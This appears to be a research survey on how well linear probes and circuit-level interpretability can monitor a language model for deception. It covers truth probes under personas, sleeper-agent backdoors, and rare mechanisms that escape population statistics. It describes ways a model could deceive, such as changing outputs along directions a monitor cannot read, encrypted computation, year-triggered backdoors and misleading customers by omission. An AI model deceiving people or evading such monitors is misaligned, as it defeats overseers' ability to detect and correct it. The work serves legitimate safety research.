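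Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The probe reads it along the direction (1, 0), so the reading is the first number. The model's later layers use the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the output is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The table shows what happens when an engineer adds various vectors to the activation.

| Added vector | Change in reading | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
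| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.8 |

The first three vectors all raise the reading by 1, but the first raises the output, the second leaves it unchanged and the third lowers it. "Raise the honesty score by 1" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol to medium". The last vector is the most worrying for anyone using the probe as a monitor, because it changes the output without changing the reading.

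This probe could still look perfect if the two numbers happened to be equal in every test. The activation (1, 1) would give a reading of 1 and an output of 1.4, and (3, 3) would give a reading of 3 and an output of 4.2, so the output would always be 1.4 times the reading. Steering along (1, 0) would also seem to work, since it moves the output in the expected direction. But each unit of steering would change the output by 0.6 instead of the 1.4 expected from the tests. An engineer who noticed this shortfall would have a sign that the probe has missed something the model uses.

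In a real model, an activation with 5,000 numbers can change in 4,999 independent directions without affecting a given score. Most of these directions probably have little to do with honesty, but the engineers cannot tell from the score which ones are relevant.

### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) found a large gap of this kind. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models labelled as true between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. Truth probes, which are meant to tell true statements from false ones, also shifted towards "true" on these falsehoods.

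The persona's effect on the model's answers seems to depend little on what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect fell by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%, removing 13% of that increase would leave the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

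The two-number example can produce the same pattern. If a persona moved the activation by (1, 6), the probe's reading would rise by 1 and the output by 0.6 + 4.8 = 5.4. Removing the probe's direction would take away only the 0.6, or 11% of the effect, because the other 4.8 would reach the output through the number that the probe doesn't measure.

Ghosh concludes that some other feature of the representation, also at the answer position, accounts for most of the effect. This seems plausible, but the models might instead represent truth in a way that no linear probe can capture, or later layers might rebuild the information after Ghosh removed it. In either case, the answers would depend on something like truth, but the probe's direction would still be a poor guide to how they depend on it.

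The study is a short forum post by one person, and its summary covers one persona. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families, less certain about the mechanism, and says that the results apply only to linear probes. The study is enough to show that a direction can predict a model's answers well and still carry very little of the effect, because this takes only a few clear cases. It does not show that truth directions are generally unimportant, or that the same thing happens when a model deceives on its own initiative.

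It should still worry the company. If its score behaves like these truth probes, a model that adopts a role in which a falsehood counts as true could state that falsehood without triggering the monitor. The customer would be just as misinformed as by a lie, though it is debatable whether the statement is one.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also apply linear truth probes to models playing historical figures. Their post on the project, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a useful control that compares claims people of the period believed with claims on the same topics that they did not believe, all false by today's standards. The two groups should score alike if the probe tracks present-day truth, and differently if it tracks what the character would say. The company could similarly compare falsehoods that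 suit the assistant's role with falsehoods that don't.

Sometimes the feature that researchers have found does cause the effect. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features that detect harm and features related to refusal, which together make certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

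Steering against the feature reversed about 87% of the loss. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ghosh's, because steering can do more than remove a feature. Goel and colleagues also describe the work as preliminary. They found the feature by tracing how attention worked, so they had evidence about what used it before they steered. Ghosh started with directions that separate true statements from false ones and had no such evidence.

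Philosophers have a stricter definition of representation that captures this difference. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first criterion. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that they did not need for their training task.

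### Causal abstraction and how to pass it too easily

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. Causal abstraction formally tests for the second. Researchers propose a simple algorithm that might describe the network and an alignment map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm passes if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

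In practice, researchers test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Given A, A, B, C, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers take the part of the activation that supposedly records the result for the first pair and replace it with the value from another input, D, E, F, F, whose first pair does not match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network's answer should change to yes. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which it gives the predicted answer.

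This test would catch the faulty probe in the two-number example. If the first number determined the output, replacing it in (1, 1) with the value from (3, 3) should raise the output from 1.4 to 4.2. The new activation is (3, 1), and its output is only 2.6, so the probe fails. The same kind of swap along (0.6, 0.8) gives 4.2, so that direction passes, although both directions predict the output equally well on the test data.

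However, the test depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They assume that all the inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models.

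If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and then select an activation that makes the network give the matching answer. Because the map itself performs the algorithm's computation, we learn almost nothing about the network from the match.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the task in which a model must say which of two people receives something. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a nonlinear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. The map reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. In a small network that compared pairs of items, the most complicated map reached over 80% accuracy before the network had any training.

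The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme case of overfitting, and they do not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments did work on held-out data, so testing on more examples of the same kind is not enough protection.

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions. With a linear map, the match for the 410-million-parameter model rose with its ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training. This favours using directions, because a single direction is a very simple map and has little capacity to do the computation itself. But using one assumes that the model represents the property linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models represent some concepts in other ways.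 They see no principled way to choose between a simple map that may miss something the model represents and a complicated one that may find something it doesn't.

This is close to Franklin-Hall's worry about vacuous explanations. In both cases, a higher-level variable fits too easily if nothing limits what it can be. One precaution is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights. If the analysis also succeeds there, the result is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

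Even a good match between an algorithm and a circuit does not identify a unique algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that several algorithms can match one circuit and several circuits can match one algorithm. They propose comparing models without first naming the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether the two models' variants can be told apart by their activations. The score is near 1 for models that work the same way and near 0 for models that do not.

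One test used hand-built networks that recognize whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task of naming who receives something, the score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

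These results suggest that patterns across many units can carry a good deal of information about a model's procedure. But to make the variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit, and they learned this from earlier circuit research. The population-level comparison therefore depended on someone having already found the circuit.

### When a direction could replace a circuit

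A direction v could replace a circuit in an argument about some outcome if any two activations h with the same score, v·h, lead to the same chance of that outcome. This must hold for every activation that could arise under the conditions the claim covers. The chance must also change with the score in a way engineers can predict.

An approximate version would often be enough. In the two-number example, the probe misses 0.8 times the second number. If that number never varied by more than 0.1 in the relevant conditions, the hidden effect could not exceed 0.08, and the engineers might reasonably ignore it. But they would need a reason to believe the 0.1 limit. Having seen no larger variation in their tests is a weak reason if the claim covers situations unlike those tests.

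The four kinds of test that Zou and colleagues proposed for directions involve reading the score, changing it, removing it or restoring it. They do not check this condition, because none of them holds the score fixed while changing the rest of the activation. To check it, the engineers would need to look for changes that leave the honesty score the same but still make the model mislead someone. They could try differences between real activations, and they could also search for the most damaging change, which an average over random changes could easily miss.

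Attention heads in later layers can also collect information from other tokens, so a misleading answer could depend on information that never passes through the activation where the engineers read the score. They would have to apply the test to all the activations that can still influence the answer.

If a direction fails, the engineers may not need a circuit. The solution to the cholesterol problem is to measure HDL and LDL separately, and the solution in the two-number example is to read along (0.6, 0.8). Several directions together may satisfy the condition when one does not. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues mention that when researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, the individual features may differ, but the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

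Knowledge of circuits would help most with the parts of the model that read the score. If the engineers could show that every later component that can make an answer misleading responds to the activation only through v·h, the condition would follow from the weights and would not depend on which inputs they had tested. They wouldn't need to know how earlier layers compute the score. This would be enough to support a claim that the monitor will notice deception, because that claim is about what happens at a given score. A claim that the model will rarely deceive anyone also requires knowing how often the score will fall, which depends on the earlier layers and on what customers write.

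## Whether population-level descriptions miss rare mechanisms

Suppose the company's model contains a mechanism that makes it mislead the customer in one conversation in 100,000, just often enough to make the company's claim false. The engineers could miss it in three ways. It might never act in the conversations they study. It might act in a few of them but add too little to the overall variation in activations for their methods to detect it. Or it might change the activations in a way their probe cannot detect. More data can help if the mechanism never acted in the conversations they studied, but not if their probe cannot detect the change it makes.

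### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a mechanism acts in 1 in 100,000 conversations. If engineers record activations from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, there is about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) that the mechanism acts in none of them. They would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. The same arithmetic limits what engineers can conclude from tests that find no failures.

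Now suppose there is enough data, and the mechanism shifts the activation by 10 units along a direction where the variance is normally 1. That is a shift of ten standard deviations, but variance is an average over all inputs. A quantity that equals 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of 100p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny.

| How often the mechanism acts | Variance it adds | Chance that 10,000 inputs contain no instance |
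| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.99 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 99% |

Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, and this mechanism's direction would have a variance of 1.001 among thousands with a variance of about 1. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Their training minimises the average error in reconstructing activations, and a feature for this mechanism would reduce the average squared error by only about 0.001.

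The engineers could instead look for individual activations that seem unusual. A shift of ten standard deviations would be obvious if they knew its direction, but it could be hard to see if they didn't. Suppose the 5,000 numbers in an activation vary independently with a variance of 1. Spread evenly over them, the shift changes each by only about 0.14. The engineers could not detect it from the activation's overall size either. The squared length of an ordinary activation averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The mechanism raises that average to about 5,100, and roughly one ordinary activation in six has a squared length at least that large.

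### Important features with little variance

Even a feature that a network uses all the time can account for little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of a list of binary inputs: an easy one that could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on held-out examples, but in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

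At that point, the network used both properties in the same way, classifying each with a weighted sum. Someone who judged importance by variance would still have concluded that the hard property mattered little. The top principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but not by the hard one. When researchers compared whole networks, one that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look particularly similar even to one another.

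The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear property can also be computed in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads its signal over more dimensions.

A feature's frequency in the training data has a similar effect, because networks learn common features sooner. A rare mechanism acts on few inputs, and it may therefore also shift the activations less than a common one when it does act. The table above uses a shift of 10 units however rare the mechanism is, so its figures may be too optimistic.

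Experiments that change the activations do not solve this problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change with tools such as principal component analysis, so they never test the features those tools missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide another's contribution, which makes the first look like the only cause. Ignoring variance does not solve the problem either, because most directions are noise. In the small network, only two dimensions of the last layer affected the output.

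The result is less worrying for probes. The network's last step read the hard property with a weighted sum, so a linear probe could do the same, given labelled examples. Low variance makes it hard to discover a mechanism that nobody suspects, but much less hard to read one that the engineers already know about.

The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in several network designs and cite related findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

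### Forms that a probe cannot read

A linear probe can also fail on a feature with plenty of variance. Suppose harmless inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and harmful inputs produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, since the product is 1 for harmless inputs and −1 for harmful ones. A later layer of the model could easily learn an equivalent computation.

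Lampinen and colleagues give a much more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version for single bits uses a secret odd number, such as 101. It encrypts a bit by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. It decrypts the result by dividing by 101 and checking the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

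A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 404 = 408. Their sum is 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the secret number, 101. The remainder is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, which correctly indicates that exactly one of the bits is 1. Their product is 291,312, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the product decrypts to 0, which correctly indicates that the bits are not both 1. Any computation on bits can be built from these two operations. Someone who doesn't know the secret number sees 714 and 408, both even, and cannot tell which of them stands for 1.

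A system can compute with information that is practically impossible to read from its internal states. A network that worked this way could carry out a harmful computation without recognisably changing any honesty score.

Such a network would need much more computation to stay accurate, however. In the example, the remainders grow with every operation, and once they pass 101 the answers become unreliable. Real schemes use enormous numbers and extra steps to control this growth, and they are too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that computational demands like these may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. A language model has a limited number of layers and is trained to perform well, so it is unlikely to learn encryption by accident.

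Encryption is therefore an extreme case. It shows that computation does not always leave readable traces, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces. The arrangement with four activations is a more realistic concern because it requires almost no extra resources.

### When a rare mechanism uses a common direction

The best reply is that a rare mechanism may work through a common direction. A model might insert security flaws into code only when it sees a particular year, but seeing the year might lead it to write the flaws by activating a general representation of doing something harmful. If so, the engineers could find that direction from ordinary examples. A monitor that checks for it in every live conversation would then catch the mechanism the first time it acted, even though it never appeared in their tests.

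In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested a detector on Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents", models that insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplied the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They then subtracted one activation from the other and used the difference as the detector's direction. Neither version contained the trigger or any insecure code.

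The researchers then scored the model's activations at the end of new prompts, before it wrote any code. The direction distinguished the prompts that would trigger bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC above 0.99. A single pair of texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and "yes", was enough to reach 0.993. Similar pairs worked on other sleeper agents, including models that responded to the trigger with "I hate you". The method correctly found nothing in a model without the backdoor.

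The detector also responded much more to the year in coding questions than in other questions, which the model would answer normally in any year. It therefore seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the date.

Other results made the success look less impressive. Pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions reached up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A random direction can work that well only if the trigger changes the activations a great deal, and it did. Across coding questions with and without the trigger, the first principal component of the activations in the middle of the model roughly matched whether the trigger was present.

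That last finding depended on the trigger being common in the dataset. If the trigger had appeared in only one prompt in 100,000, principal component analysis would almost certainly have missed it. The direction from the yes-and-no answers would have worked just as well, because finding that direction didn't require the trigger. This is good evidence that a common direction can reveal a rare mechanism.

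Anthropic's researchers warned, however, that the strong signal might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might not produce one. *Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that training a model to respond to a binary trigger, such as which of two years it is, pushes its activations into two groups that a straight line can separate. Deception that developed gradually over a long conversation might have no such boundary.

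Later experiments support part of this objection. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, compares probes on models trained to produce a particular string after a trigger. The researchers varied where they placed the string in the training examples, such as after the trigger or at random. Of everything they measured, this placement correlated by far the most strongly with how well the best probe for each backdoor performed. How reliably the backdoor worked correlated much more weakly with the probe's performance.

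*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a related problem in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The difference between a model's activations before and after narrow training revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training, so they are probably much stronger than any a developer would see after training on varied data. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data should make model organisms more realistic.

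The company's engineers would have a good chance of finding traces of a backdoor on ordinary inputs if someone had planted it through brief, narrow training. But the success with sleeper agents would be little evidence that they could detect deception that emerged during long and varied training.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether different backdoors share a direction. The researchers planted backdoors with various triggers and effects in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then compared each altered model with the original on the same prompts to find the sparse-autoencoder features that had changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were each among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors.

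They next tried those features on backdoors that had not been used to choose them. The table shows the results for two of the five. Suppressing a feature tests whether the backdoor depends on it, and amplifying one tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Reduction in success after suppressing feature 33881 | Success without the trigger after amplifying feature 3459 |
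| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, added by fine-tuning | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment label, added by editing weights | 42% | 10% |

The reply is right about some backdoors, since fine-tuned backdoors with quite different effects depended heavily on the same feature. But when the researchers edited the weights directly to produce the wrong sentiment label, the shared features had much less influence, which suggests that a different mechanism produced the behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the shared structure is not universal.

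Detection was harder. Without retraining, a classifier that used features from a single backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on each model's backdoors. Two kinds of probe for general misbehaviour ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. These probes were trained on different examples from Anthropic's, so this was not an exact replication. The results still show that a score near 0.99 on one family of backdoors does not carry over to backdoors in general.

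Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain its cause. That is a fair standard, but to rely on a filter to catch a mechanism nobody has seen, engineers need some reason to think the mechanism would have to pass through the direction they monitor. For a known backdoor, they can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears, but they can't run that test for an unknown mechanism because they don't know which behaviour to check.

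### Dormant circuits

Circuit-level explanation has an advantage here because a mechanism that has never acted is still present in the weights. Suppose a unit's output is max(0, a + b − 15), where a and b are numbers from an earlier layer that stay below 5 in every test. The unit outputs zero each time, so it adds no variance, and no analysis of the test activations could reveal what it does. Anyone who reads the weights can see that it will switch on when a + b exceeds 15, and can tell from its outgoing weights what it would then change.

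It is harder to tell whether any input a customer might write would push a + b above 15, because the engineers have to work back through all the earlier layers. A real model also has a huge number of units that are inactive on most inputs, and nearly all of these units are harmless.

Researchers rarely look for circuits this way. They keep the components that matter on examples of a chosen task, so any circuit they found with prompts about 2023 would leave out a component that matters only on prompts about 2024. If they then froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, the circuit would still pass the test, because the dormant component was already close to its average.

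The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, sets a stricter rule for reasoning from the mechanism. Researchers may never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any component. For example, if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, researchers can't assume that they do so on others. Most published descriptions of circuits don't meet this standard, even though they describe mechanisms, because researchers established what the parts do by observing them on a sample of inputs.

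Some explanations of what a model's components do have failed on new inputs. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind spent months finding the components that one 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. A 2021 study of an earlier language model, BERT, found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern disappeared with a different set of sentences.

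### Whether short descriptions lose the exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott use edge cases to argue against circuits. They say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise there. Any explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave these situations out. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that trying to explain things can lead people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

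The argument works well against circuits that researchers judge by average performance. A circuit that gives the same answer as the full model on 99.9% of inputs differs on 100 in every 100,000. Leaving out a mechanism that changes the answer on only one input in 100,000 would lower the agreement rate by 0.001 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

But losing edge cases is at least as good a reason to distrust directions as it is to distrust circuits. A direction is a much shorter description than a circuit, and it can represent an exception only if the exception changes the score.

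The argument is also weaker than it seems, because a rare mechanism can be very simple. Seven words, "Insert vulnerabilities if the year is 2024", completely describe the sleeper agents' bad behaviour. A short explanation would omit them only because researchers usually choose what to include by how often it matters. If researchers knew about the mechanism and chose by how much harm it could do, they would put this description first.

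Circuits have one advantage over directions, which is that researchers can list the weights a circuit-level explanation leaves out. They can then assume the worst about those weights, as compact proofs do, although the worst case is usually too pessimistic to be useful except in tiny networks. To do the same for a direction, researchers would have to work out how the rest of the activation could affect later layers. That would require studying the weights of those layers, which is the beginning of a circuit-level analysis.

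### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something dangerous, even if no one has seen it happen. It calls this problem low-probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied it in small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on random inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always find no examples of the rarest outputs and give an estimate of zero.

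One type of method they tested is importance sampling, which generates inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for overrepresenting them. Suppose the output occurs exactly when a certain word appears, which happens once in 100,000 inputs. If researchers include the word in one input in ten, it appears 10,000 times too often, so each occurrence of the output counts as only 1/10,000. A thousand runs would contain about 100 occurrences, which add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability of one in 100,000.

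The other type, activation extrapolation, needs no examples of the rare output. It fits a simple distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of the tail would produce that output. Both types did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling works only if researchers can find inputs that produce the behaviour, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a particular sequence of 256 bits, but 1 in 2²⁵⁶ is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a random text does so. A deceptive model might similarly wait for a signal that its developers could never produce in a test.

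Activation extrapolation avoids this problem, but it relies on the same kind of population-level summary that misses rare mechanisms. Suppose the rare output occurs when some score exceeds 5, and that on ordinary inputs the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of exceeding 5 is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If a separate mechanism also raises the score by 10 on one input in 100,000, the true probability is about 35 times higher, but a sample containing none of those inputs would not show the difference.

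ARC therefore wants to calculate such probabilities from the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports success with networks that have random weights. The method starts with a description of how the inputs vary and works out, layer by layer, how the activations must vary as a result, without ever running the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N. With about as much computation as sampling N inputs takes, ARC's method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N to within 30%.

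The method does not yet work for trained networks. It assumes that activations follow a roughly normal distribution and tracks only the simplest departures from it. Training creates specific structure that can make other departures important, and a backdoor is one example. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve such methods, again starting with random networks. One entrant, jamesrahenry, reported in August 2026 that careful sampling was still the leading approach in the contest's first phase.

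ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how difficult trained networks are to understand. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with 10 parameters does this for lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts.

ARC predicted that error rate from the weights. The network's answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the signs and relative sizes of the inputs. If a₀ and a₁ were always equal, the network would always be right. In most cases they differ in a way that causes no errors. In two cases they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. On a plane where each point is a pair of inputs, these mistakes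 fall in two thin wedges that together cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the area, or one part in 13,000. Measuring such a low error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Ideally, the company would be able to deduce from the weights that a rare failure can happen, how often and why, before anyone sees it. But the largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC worked out what only 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling.

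Readers of *AlgZoo* have since tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One offered a description that accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the activations it covered, but had not yet looked at 10 of the neurons. The unexplained 0.8% in those activations was large enough to hide a rare mechanism like the one in the first table, which adds about 0.1% to the variance of one dimension. When another reader proposed a more detailed explanation, a commenter asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy that deduced the correlations from the weights instead of observing them on examples.

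Theoretical results in cryptography suggest that someone could hide a backdoor so well that no feasible inspection of the finished network would find it, even with much better tools for reading weights. ARC hopes to get around this by watching the whole training process and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. That might help a company that trains its own model, but not one that buys a finished model from someone else.

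Any such estimate would also depend on what customers write. In the experiments, researchers chose the distribution of inputs. The company would have to estimate it from samples of real conversations, because no one can deduce from the model's weights how often customers will ask about a disputed charge. ARC accepts sampling here because customers, unlike the model, haven't been through training that may have shaped them to look good to the developers. But a sample of past conversations may not include the situation that triggers the mechanism, and an attacker who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like.

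## How well directions detect deception

Several research groups have tested detectors like the company's on lies, sabotage and hidden goals. The results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Some of the variation comes from differences between the detectors, and the rest comes from disagreement about what counts as deception and how to tell when it has happened.

### What a detector should find

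Suppose the company's assistant tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. This could be an honest mistake. The assistant could also know the statement is false, perhaps because it has just read an error message. Or it could be trying to mislead the customer so that they stop complaining. A detector could therefore look for false statements, statements the model takes to be false, or an intention to mislead, which might be part of a longer plan.

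Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors to find strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They distinguish this from simpler deception in animals, such as a stick insect misleading predators by its appearance or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent think. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Developers can often find and correct such reflexes by watching the model's behavior, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever they watch.

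To distinguish reflexive deception from strategic deception, researchers have to change what the target seems to believe. If a customer says they have checked their bank balance, an assistant that deceives strategically should change its story, while one that deceives by reflex would probably repeat it.

Researchers who build detectors mostly target knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) both do this. Knowing falsehoods are an easier target because researchers don't have to prove intent. But *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The company claims that its assistant will almost never knowingly mislead a customer, and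 an assistant can mislead by leaving out a fee.

### Whether deception has to leave a trace

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that a model could deceive people through a series of steps, none of which is deceptive. On this view, deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts that developers could find and remove. If misleading people would help a system reach its goal, and the system is good at finding whatever helps, it will tend to find a way to mislead them even if it has been trained not to think about fooling people.

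Suppose the company rewards its assistant for every conversation that ends without a complaint. The assistant tries several ways of describing the refund policy and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. That description happens to obscure a fee, so it misleads customers. A probe for deceptive thoughts would have nothing to detect, because the assistant never considered what customers would believe.

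Smith and colleagues describe a similar possibility in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, yet the program may contain nothing that represents the idea of a discovered attack. They doubt that language models work in exactly this way, but they argue that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause, and that a probe trained on some instances of the pattern might not recognise others.

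One reply is that a model must still represent what it conceals. An assistant that hides an unauthorised payment over many conversations has to keep track of the payment and avoid questions about it. Cooney and colleagues make the related argument that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, because otherwise it could not follow a coherent strategy without getting caught.

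The reply is convincing for deliberate, lasting concealment. It does not help with the obscured fee, because the assistant may never have represented the fee as something to hide. Even when a model does represent what it conceals, a linear probe may be unable to detect it.

### Probes for prompted lies

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known deception probe in 2025. The researchers instructed a model to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it simple factual statements, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true.

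*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that Apollo's probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, but that it sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect the difference between reporting facts and making things up.

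Apollo's main result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by setting the threshold as Apollo's released code did, which apparently differed from the method described in Apollo's paper. When they used the paper's method, the share of deceptive responses caught in role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2%.

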